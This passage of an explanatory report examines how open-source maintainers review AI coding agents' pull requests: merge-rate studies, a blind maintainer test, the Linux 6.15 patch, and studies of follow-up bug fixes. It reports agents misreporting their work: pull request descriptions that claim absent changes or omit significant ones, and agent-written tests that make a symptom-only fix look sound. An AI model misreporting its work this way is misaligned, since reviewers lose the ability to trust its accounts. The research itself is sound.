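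The estimate is too low even if reviewers sometimes find the harder defects. Suppose there are 100 defects, half as easy to find as the SQL injection in the 2021 experiment (found 65% of the time) and half as hard as the unchecked number (21%). Two reviewers working separately would each find about 43, with about 23 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 80. Together they would have found 63 different defects, leaving 37, but the estimated number left would be only 17.

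Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that software doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) compared several versions of the method and found none accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. More elaborate versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others, but Briand and colleagues warn that capture-recapture estimates are occasionally far too high or far too low. The simple formula is also very sensitive to the overlap when the numbers are small. If A and B had only two defects in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 60.

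The method does not suit ordinary pull requests well. Many have at most one human reviewer, and when there are two, the second can usually see the first one's comments and has little reason to repeat them. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, while shared blind spots lower the estimate. A project could instead ask four or more people to review a sample of merged changes separately, but projects like DataFusion and Godot already have too few reviewers for the changes waiting for review.

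## What do acceptance and rejection rates say about reviewers' judgement?

Few projects can spare four people to review the same change, so most research on how maintainers judge agents' work relies on GitHub's record of whether the project merged each pull request. If maintainers merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, it could mean that agents write worse code, that reviewers catch more of the defects in agents' code, or that they reject more of agents' sound work. Studies also disagree on whether agents' merge rate is lower.

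### Why the merge rate depends on the sample

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that the same developers had opened in the same projects without declaring its use. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The Claude Code pull requests date from February to April 2025, the tool's first ten weeks, but more than half of the others are older. Maintainers merged 87.0% of the others that date from those ten weeks, which narrows the gap from about seven percentage points to three.

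*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers projects with at least 100 stars in the AIDev dataset, which runs to August 2025. Maintainers of these projects merged 85.8% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 82.6% of those by people and 55.0% of those by GitHub's Copilot agent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) used the agents' pull requests from the same dataset but included those still waiting for a decision. The table shows how much including them changes the merge rate.

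| Author | Open pull requests left out | Open pull requests counted as not merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| People | 82.6% | not reported |

Maintainers had merged 2,139 Copilot pull requests, which is 55.0% of the 3,891 that had closed but 43.0% of all 4,970, including those still open.

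Claude Code did better in the matched comparison than in either column of the table, probably because of who was using it. The researchers dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests because they couldn't find enough of the same developer's other work in the project. The remaining pull requests came from developers with some history in the project, who presumably knew what its maintainers wanted. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) points out that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works in the project.

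*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) found that merge rates rise with human involvement. Git, the software that stores a project's history, records both who wrote each set of edits and who committed it. Maintainers merged about 48% of pull requests when an AI agent did both, 64% when the agent wrote the code and a person committed it, and about 82% when Git listed a person for both.

Merge rates also vary with the type of task. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Task type doesn't explain the gap between Codex and Copilot, because Codex had the higher rate in all ten main task types. The gap could still come from differences between the people and projects that use each agent.

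Even within one dataset, whether agent or human pull requests are merged more often can depend on how they are compared. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that specify a system's servers, networks and access rights. Projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests and 87.4% of those that didn't declare an agent but had traces of one in their commits. But within the same project, after adjusting for size and a few other factors, these undeclared agent pull requests were four percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones.

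This can happen if agents do most of their work in projects that merge nearly everything. The table gives an invented example.

| | Agents' pull requests merged | People's pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient project | 72 of 80 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Strict project | 12 of 20 (60%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Both projects | 84 of 100 (84%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Agents do worse in each project but better overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox, so we should compare pull requests within projects to learn how maintainers treat agents' work. In Barrak and colleagues' data, pull requests that openly came from an agent had a larger deficit (8.4 points), even for the same type of change in the same project.

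The figures for human contributions aren't purely human either. Barrak and colleagues found that about a third of the pull requests that seemed human came from simple automation bots, such as those that update a project's dependencies. Of the rest, 12.3% had traces of an AI agent.

Even a perfectly matched comparison wouldn't show how well reviewers judge, because worse submissions and distrustful reviewers can lower the merge rate by the same amount. Suppose 10% of people's submissions are defective, and reviewers catch half of those and accept 95% of the sound ones. They will merge 90.5% of people's submissions. If 24% of an agent's submissions are defective and reviewers judge them in the same way, they will merge 84.2%. They will also merge 84.2% if the agent's work is as good as people's and they still catch half of the defective submissions, but distrust the agent and accept only 88%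 of the sound ones.

### Why a refusal isn't a caught error

Researchers have read samples of rejected agent pull requests to find out what went wrong. Ehsani and colleagues picked 600 and identified the main reason for rejection for each of the 562 that were still available.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 142 |
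| Failed automated tests or did not build | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Contained only setup or trial changes | 13 |
| Agent did not follow reviewers' instructions | 9 |
| Description misunderstood the task | 7 |
| Licence or ownership concerns | 4 |
| Sent to the wrong branch of the project | 2 |

The largest group of rejections shows no sign that a person judged the code. Faulty code accounts for 133 rejections, but the automated tests or the build had already failed in 99 of them. Incorrect or incomplete code was the main reason in only 34 cases, or 6%.

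In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Of the 353 that were rejected, 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. Agent failure could therefore account for between 36% and 69% of rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were due to bad code. Both figures include failures that automated tests found.

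Rejection rates include some pull requests that no maintainer decided to reject. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and another 109 from people. Inactivity explained about a third of the rejections for the agent Devin, which can close its own pull requests after a week without activity. Some contributors had opened a pull request only to see what an agent would do with a task.

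Of the rejected pull requests in the same sample, 1.1% of agents' and 0.9% of people's were rejected mainly because they introduced a bug or broke compatibility. These shares are small partly because 69% of the agents' rejected pull requests and 62% of the people's had no explanation. Reviewers seem to find more faults when they do comment. According to Farrag, Hindi and colleagues found that functional failures were the most common problem among agents' rejected pull requests that had review comments.

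Rejection rates also don't count errors that somebody fixed before a merge. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports 102 pull requests with such fixes. Maintainers rejected 92 of the Claude Code pull requests in its sample, citing technical problems in four cases and giving no reason in 59. Even if all 59 unexplained rejections were due to bugs, only 63 pull requests would have been rejected for faulty code, compared with the 102 that were fixed and merged.

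Human pull requests are often revised too. Contributors or maintainers revised 41.5% of those that were merged, compared with 45% for Claude Code, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Checking maintainers' decisions by running the code

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some of these decisions were right, using 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software faster. Ordinary tests can't show a speedup, because slow code can still give the right answers, so a maintainer has to measure the speed or trust somebody else's measurement.

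The researchers managed to run 23 rejected changes that were submitted with a measured improvement, and only 6 achieved the claimed improvement. They also ran 30 merged changes, of which 18 achieved the claimed improvement, 3 improved performance by less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the merged changes also altered what the software did with inputs that the tests didn't cover.

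60% of the merged changes delivered, compared with 26% of the refused ones. This is some evidence that maintainers can tell good changes from bad ones, but it isn't strong, because the researchers chose the two groups differently. All of the refused changes reported a measurement, while all of the merged ones changed a test. The check on the refused changes was also only a pilot, with three runs per change and workloads built mostly by an agent.

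Maintainers don't seem to have picked out the better changes by weighing the evidence in each pull request. They accepted changes with tests no more often than changes without them. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests the project had already merged. Relying on an agent's record saves time and may often give the right answer, but it won't help a maintainer notice when a usually reliable agent gets something wrong.

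### A blind test of maintainers

In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three Python projects judged 296 AI-written patches without knowing where the patches came from. Two maintained scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintained Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintained pytest, which runs tests. The patches addressed real problems from the projects' past, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code automatically by running tests. 265 of the patches had passed those tests.

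The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They worked on GitHub, reviewed much as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They accepted only about 68% of the human patches.

The researchers used that 68% as a baseline, since it would be unfair to expect AI patches to do better than work the projects had already accepted. They divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

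adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%.

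The division also assumes that the maintainers never accept a defective patch. If all the human patches were sound, 68% is an estimate of *a*, the acceptance rate for sound work. If the maintainers also accept one in ten defective patches, only 41% of the AI patches in the example are sound, because 68% of 41 plus 10% of 59 is about 34. The adjusted rate therefore probably overestimates how much of the AI work was sound, unless the maintainers were stricter with AI patches than with human ones.

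Maintainers who rejected a patch could say that it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Quality was a particular weakness of GPT-5 compared with Anthropic's models. A verbose patch can still work correctly, so not all the rejected patches were defective. But some behaved wrongly despite passing the tests, so maintainers evidently catch problems that tests miss.

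They also turned down about 15 of the 47 human patches that their own projects had once accepted. They were asking for changes, not closing the patches for good. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, so roughly half of those they sent back needed only finishing touches. Still, a maintainer's decision depends partly on taste, or on who is reviewing, so we can't treat every refusal as proof that something was wrong with the patch.

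The researchers don't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do much better. The human patches in the benchmark were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines.

In the experiment, the maintainers had to ignore missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline. They also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, though they knew the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

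### What earns a submission a reading

These maintainers were paid by the hour to read every patch. Volunteers can choose what to read, and many submissions fail because nobody chooses to read them. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with code review experience how they choose. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

Two-thirds of respondents (66.5%) want an AI-authored pull request to pass its automated tests before they start reviewing it, and 56.9% want a clear statement of its purpose. The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). About half (51.0%) would put off a very large change that the author hadn't split into parts, and the same share would put off one that changed the software's behaviour without adding tests. A third (33.9%) would do so if the author hadn't answered earlier comments.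 Only 19.2% said they apply the same criteria whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The survey also asked what makes an AI-authored pull request from a newcomer credible. More than 80% of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to first feedback and to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me". Nearly as many (77.8%) valued a suitable scope. Only 23.4% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile.

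Rahman and colleagues explain these preferences by noting that AI makes it easy for anyone to attach a fluent description to code they don't understand. Answering a reviewer's questions about that code is harder, though that may change, since DataFusion's maintainers already get replies that look like unedited AI output. The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that a poorly prepared submission leaves to the reviewer. A pull request can look finished while its purpose, its testing or the person responsible for it remains unclear, and the reviewer then has to fill in what is missing.

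Most reviewers don't accept a change just because it passes the tests. Survey respondents rated how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the tests had passed. For a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% said they probably would if a person had written it, but only 19.7% if an AI had. For simple clean-up, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. Hardly anyone would accept security-sensitive code on this basis, whether a person or an AI had written it. The question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so the researchers treat these differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship alone.

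Reviewers' actions don't fully match what they say. Respondents put great weight on testing, but Qi and colleagues found that performance changes with tests were no more likely to be merged than those without. Only 12.6% of respondents said they would close a suspected drive-by pull request from a newcomer because it looked like unmodified AI output, yet the maintainers of Transformers and Click gave no reason for more than 300 of the pull requests they had labelled as slop. Differences between projects probably explain some of this, since most respondents don't face what the maintainers of those two projects face. People also tend to describe themselves as more patient than they are when they have a long queue to review.

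## Which errors in AI-written code passed review, and why were they missed?

Reviewers say they are stricter when they think an AI wrote the code. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. But they can be stricter only if they know an AI wrote the code. In 2025 a Linux maintainer merged a patch without knowing that an AI had written it, and later said this was why he had missed a mistake.

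### The Linux 6.15 patch

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who works on the kernel (the core of Linux), gave a conference talk about using language models in kernel development. The Linux news site LWN covered the talk in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025). One of Levin's examples was a patch that had gone into version 6.15 under his name. A language model had written all of it, including the description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch but hadn't told the other reviewers about the model.

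The patch changed a hash table in the kernel's tracing code, which records what the kernel is doing. A hash table sorts entries into a fixed number of buckets so that a program can find them quickly. The patch replaced hand-written code for the table with the kernel's standard hash table tools. The old code gave the number of buckets as 128, while the standard tools take the exponent, 7, since 128 is 2 to the 7th power. The model converted the number correctly and removed a step that was no longer needed.

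The line that created the table used to end with the marking `__read_mostly`, which the new line left out. Processors copy memory in small blocks called cache lines. When one processor core changes a value, the others have to fetch the whole block again, even if they only need an unchanged value stored next to it. The marking groups a variable with others that the kernel often reads but rarely changes, which keeps it out of blocks that change often. Without the marking, the kernel produces the same results but may be slightly slower.

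An LWN reader called adobriyan noticed that the marking was lost on the day the article appeared. The kernel has a version of the standard tool that keeps the marking, but the model hadn't used it.

Developers disagreed about how much this mattered. Another reader, comex, pointed out that only the two ends of such a large table can share a block with other variables, and that newer kernel guidance recommends using the marking sparingly, so removing it might be an improvement. But comex still called it a mistake, because the description would have mentioned a deliberate removal. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had merged the patch, first thought it was a bug. He then decided that the marking could probably be removed, since the table is only used for trace output, where speed isn't critical. But he said the removal should have been a separate patch. Levin accepted that there was an issue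 with the patch, but suggested that the commenters were making too much of a small problem.

The removal was probably harmless, so it may not count as a defect. But nobody had intended it, two experts missed it, and a more damaging change could have passed review in the same way.

Rostedt explained his side in *ReviewGPT* (nevets, 2025), a comment under his LWN username. He thought that Levin had written the patch and wouldn't have lightly removed the marking without mentioning it. Relying on the author in this way was sensible, since reviewers can't examine everything equally closely and a careful colleague's description would probably mention such a change. But it works only if the colleague made the edits. Rostedt had suspected that some kind of script had produced the patch and considered asking Levin about it. He said he would have looked more closely and caught the removal if he had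 known how the patch was produced.

Reviewers' trust in Levin's name seems to be only part of the explanation, because Levin missed the removal too. He knew that a model had written the patch, and he had written the file that defines the standard hash-table tools. He had felt comfortable sending the patch because he knew that file so well.

### Do reviewers look harder at code labelled as AI-written?

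Several experiments have tested whether reviewers treat the same code differently depending on who they think wrote it. Of these, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) best supports Rostedt. The researchers asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix bugs in code by GitHub's Copilot, and told half of them where the code came from. Those who were told fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 didn't realise that an AI had written the code.

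In one small experiment, a participant saw the numbers 1, 2 and 3 written directly into a path-finding program and thought they must have some special meaning. Copilot had copied them from the example's expected output. The experiment's result only just reached statistical significance. In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?* (excors, 2025), an LWN reader argues that missing such errors is a general problem, because reviewers have learned to look for the errors that well-meaning people make and may not think to look for stranger ones.

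In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. All the code came from project versions that predated AI coding tools, with some faults added, but the researchers labelled certain parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for one complex 25-line section. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length as for unlabelled code, which suggests that they weren't reading it in more detail. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found.

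In interviews, one game developer reported giving people the same benefit of the doubt that Rostedt gave Levin. The developer assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason, but when an AI wrote it, the code just looked strange. Other reviewers trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, so they looked mainly for problems of style. An AI label can therefore make reviewers either more or less likely to notice a defect.

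The two largest experiments found no effect from labeling a suggestion as coming from a person or an AI. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 people each reviewed a code change with a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong suggestions about as readily under either label, but accepted more of them when the code was complex.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code. The description said whether the author had used AI and was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or on how many comments they left. Some may not have noticed the disclosure, but they may also have seen nothing unusual in using AI, since 97.8% of them used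 it to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which engineers who hadn't adopted AI rated AI-assisted authors as less competent, while those who had adopted it didn't.

The engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure if they thought a senior engineer had written it. The effect was small, and they left just as many comments, so the evidence is stronger that an author's standing affects reviewers' opinions of code than that it affects how closely they read it. Reviewers may not notice this influence. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

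These results make Rostedt's trust in Levin easy to believe, but they give less reason to think a label would have helped. Only Tang and colleagues found that people caught more errors when they knew AI was involved, and their participants had been told to look for bugs. Reviewers who see AI-written code every day may soon stop treating the label as a warning.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

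Rostedt relied on the description as well as the name. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests on how well their descriptions matched the code. The score uses rough signals, such as whether a pull request that mentions tests changes any test files. It flagged 406 of the pull requests, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched.

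The researchers also hand-classified 432 pull request descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. False claims can be easy to catch, especially if the pull request contains no code at all, but omissions are harder because the reviewer has to notice something in the code that the description gave no reason to look for.

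Maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 pull requests flagged for inaccurate descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This is weak evidence that they usually notice the inaccuracies, because 234 of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and maintainers merged just eight of those. Many of the 234 were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for placeholder text such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged 107 of the 172 flagged pull requests from other agents, or 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' other work. Some of the 107 will have had accurate descriptions, because about a quarter of the flags in a hand-checked sample were false alarms.

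*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match the code closely. This could make the exceptions more dangerous, since a reviewer who nearly always finds the descriptions accurate has little reason to keep checking them. Neither study's method would be likely to detect a description that was right about everything except one lost marking.

Long explanations can also make code harder to review. Lamb describes a DataFusion pull request with very long code comments. After being asked several times to read the comments and restate them in their own words, the contributor cut the change from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

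### Correct code for the wrong problem

DataFusion also received a series of patches, from different authors, to the code that plans subqueries. A subquery is a question inside another question, such as "which customers spent more than the average customer?" Each patch added a special case to make one more kind of query work. According to Lamb, each also introduced several bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped taking such patches and began to design a general solution. Lamb gives this as an example in a post about reviewing AI-generated pull requests, but doesn't say which patches were written by agents or how many the project merged.

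An invented example shows how a patch like this can look fine in review. Suppose someone asks a database for all customers with no orders. A planner might speed this up by counting each customer's orders in a table, then looking for customers with a count of zero. But if the planner builds that table from the list of orders, customers without orders won't be in it, and the query will find nobody. The same shortcut works for customers with three orders, so a reviewer who sees it pass that test could easily approve it. Users would then get a wrong answer without any error message.

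Each DataFusion patch could seem reasonable because it fixed the query it was written for. To see the problem, a reviewer had to consider other queries and whether special cases were the right approach. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but treats a symptom, or solves a problem that nobody has.

Tests written by the same agent do little to catch these errors, because the agent tends to repeat its misunderstanding in them. LeadDev describes a .NET pull request in which Copilot's agent prevented one way a failure could occur without finding the cause, then wrote tests to show that the change worked. The .NET team noticed the problem and didn't merge the pull request. The agent's tests for the Base64 fix had a similar gap. Tests couldn't have caught the error in the Linux patch, because losing the marking didn't change any of the kernel's results.

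### Missing checks

In March 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released a library for OAuth, the system that lets people log in to one service through another. Claude helped write most of it, according to the blog post *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider*. When a user approves a login, the server sends the user's browser to a return address with a secret code. The server must first check that the address belongs to the application that asked for the login, or an attacker could have the code sent to their own site. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj*, a security advisory from May 1, 2025, reports that the library didn't make this check.

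OpenCVE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025) includes a note from the library's author, who admits that they thought about the check a lot during design but "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code". Neither ignorance of the requirement nor trust in another person's reputation can explain this mistake. Missing code is hard to spot because there is no faulty line for a reviewer to notice. Most reviewers in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues also overlooked a missing check, in that case on a number.

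Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced, lists other cases that look similar. In MyTube, a program that Claude Code had worked on, someone who hadn't logged in could register a passkey (a replacement for a password) and become an administrator. In pdfme, a PDF library, code from the agent Devin would unpack a small compressed file until it filled the computer's memory. The tracker traces each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw, looks for signs of an AI tool in that commit, and uses language models to confirm the cause. This is decent evidence that AI wrote the faulty code, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it, so these two cases can't explain why a reviewer would miss such a flaw.

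### People make these mistakes too

When someone at Levin's talk asked whether people might trust language models too much, Levin answered that humans are often wrong too. Lamb says all the faults he sees in AI-generated code are common in human pull requests. People forget security checks, write tests based on their own misunderstandings and leave things out of descriptions. This objection is right about the errors themselves, since none of them is unique to AI and a handful of cases can't show that AI makes them more often.

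But the objection doesn't address how reviewers decide what to check. If Levin had edited the line himself, he would have had to delete the marking, and he would probably have noticed and explained the deletion, so his silence would have been good evidence that the marking was still there. Because a model made the edit, his silence showed only that he hadn't noticed the deletion either. An author's reputation is less informative when the author didn't write the code, and reviewers who don't know that someone or something else wrote it will rely too much on that reputation.

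Levin also pointed out that the kernel had accepted patches from automated tools for more than a decade. Rostedt replied that people who send such patches normally say they used a tool. When he uses one himself, he includes the script he gave it so reviewers can check whether he asked for the right thing.

Reviewers can also ask a human author why a line changed. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), which covers the disclosure proposals that followed Levin's talk, reports that the kernel developer David Hildenbrand worries about contributors who can't explain their patches and simply pass his questions on to the tool. Levin could have answered questions about his patch. Asking about the missing marking would probably have been enough to get it restored, but nobody asked because nobody had noticed it was gone.

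## Does merged AI-written code need more repair?

A reader discovered the missing marking in the Linux patch by chance. Researchers usually estimate how often merged code contains defects by counting follow-up fixes, which are later changes that repair a problem the merged code introduced. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from the same projects, all with at least 500 GitHub stars. The agents' changes needed a fix somewhat more often.

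### Matching a fix to the change it repairs

Projects rarely record which earlier change caused a bug, so the researchers had to work it out. For each merged pull request, they first looked for candidate fixes. A candidate had to merge in the same project within 30 days, have a "fix" label in the dataset and edit at least one of the same files. Files that change in nearly every pull request, such as changelogs, didn't count.

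This filter lets in many unrelated changes. Suppose an agent changes how a program reads dates, and two weeks later somebody corrects an error message elsewhere in the same file. The correction counts as a candidate even though the agent's change was fine. The researchers checked whether each candidate fixed a problem that the earlier change had introduced. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs of changes by hand and agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the other 4,716. One of the researchers later reviewed 60 pairs that the model had labelled as direct fixes and agreed with the label on 54. The model's error rate was the same for agents' and people's code.

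The researchers could follow 4,505 of the agent pull requests for a full 30 days. Of these, 1,032 (22.9%) had a candidate fix, but only 203 (4.5%) had a verified one. Counting every candidate the filter found as a real fix would have made the repair rate about five times as high.

To compare agents with people, the researchers used only the period up to June 28, 2025, which their data covers for both.

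| | Agents' merges (2,012) | People's merges (4,063) | Odds ratio within projects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% | 1.41 (1.19 to 1.68) |
| Verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% | 1.62 (1.10 to 2.39) |

The odds of a fix are the chance of needing one divided by the chance of not needing one. Because fixes were so rare, odds 1.62 times as high mean a rate about 1.6 times as high. The filter gave the right direction for the difference, but it understated the relative gap and greatly overstated how much repair each group needed.

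In absolute terms, the gap is 1.3 percentage points, or about one extra fix for every 75 merges. Its size is uncertain because only 169 merges in the comparison had a verified fix. The true odds of a fix for agents' merges could be anywhere from 10% higher to more than twice as high. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of the change or the type of task, so agents may have done work that needs more fixes no matter who does it.

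Maintainers would have struggled to predict which agent pull requests would need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four measures visible at merge time: how long review took, the number of commits, how much the code changed after it was first submitted, and the number of review items. Across all projects, pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others on these measures. Within a project, the number of commits was more informative. Ten times as many commits was associated with 6.1 times the odds of a fix, or roughly 1.7 times for each doubling. Most fixes follow changes that looked ordinary, but a change that needed many commits before merging may deserve a second look.

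### Working backwards from bug fixes

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked for the changes that had introduced bugs by working back from the fixes. They used 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones from Python projects, with data up to November 2025. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash", "fix" and "resolve", then applied SZZ, a standard method that takes the lines a fix changed, finds the earlier commit that last edited them, and treats that commit as the source of the bug.

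The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal quarters. In all four, SZZ traced bugs to commits in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. Only the difference in the last quarter was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it was tiny. Running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for this would leave none of the differences significant.

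These results are weaker evidence against the higher fix rate than they seem. A commit message like "resolve merge conflicts" contains one of the keywords but has nothing to do with a bug. SZZ can also trace a bug to a commit that only renamed something on the faulty line. If such errors affect agents' and people's code alike, they make the two groups look more similar than they are. Four-fifths of the merges that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first flagged had no verified fix, and the SZZ study had no comparable check on its matches.

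*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a cruder method on a much larger scale. It took more than 60 million bug-fix commits by people and checked whether an AI tool had made the previous commit to the same file. AI tools had done so less often than their share of each project's commits would predict. But the count leaves out fixes made by agents, which could be a large share of the repairs to agents' code.

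Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that bug fixes changed agents' code more often than people's. They tracked the lines added in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, recording when a later commit changed or deleted each line and the commit's purpose. Overall, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as people's (1.11 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45), but bug-fixing commits changed agents' lines at 1.51 times the human rate (1.06 to 2.16). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

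This result depends on correctly identifying which commits are bug fixes. Xia and Miller classified commits by keywords and file types, and used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the same design to their own data from 215 projects and found that the excess of bug fixes depended on how commits were classified. They also had three language models classify the commits that changed agents' or people's code. After correcting for the models' typical mistakes, they found that bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed agents' code and about 24% of those that changed people's code.

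Both studies could still be right. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab used agent pull requests from before August 2025, while Xia and Miller had nearly a year of newer ones. One study also measured a share of commits and the other a rate per line, and the two measures can give different results because a bug fix can change one line or hundreds.

### Code that lasts and problems that last

An earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found no sign that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's, if every pull request counts equally. If every line counts equally, the difference within projects is no longer significant, because a few very large pull requests dominate the result.

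The researchers explain the problem with an invented project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines added but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

In their later study, they tried 44 combinations of such choices. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24 combinations and a shorter time in only one, with no significant difference in the rest. For Devin, which works more independently, 40 of the 44 showed no significant difference. The claim that agents' code is disposable therefore has little support, at least for code from 2025.

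But code can survive because it works or because nobody has found what is wrong with it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked for problems directly by comparing files before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 projects. It used static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The tools found 484,366 problems, 89.3% of them "code smells", meaning code that may work but is harder to maintain.

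Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that problems that don't disappear early tend to stay, although the two groups come from different code. Some of the other 77% may have disappeared without anyone noticing them, since deleting or rewriting the surrounding code also removes a problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems the tools reported and found that about 86% were real.

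The most common error that could make a program fail, by far, was using a name that the code never defined. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but didn't define the constant, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In firecrawl, a web-crawling tool, Devin's code passed a variable that didn't exist. A maintainer fixed it after 42 days, too late to count as a follow-up fix in a study with a 30-day limit.

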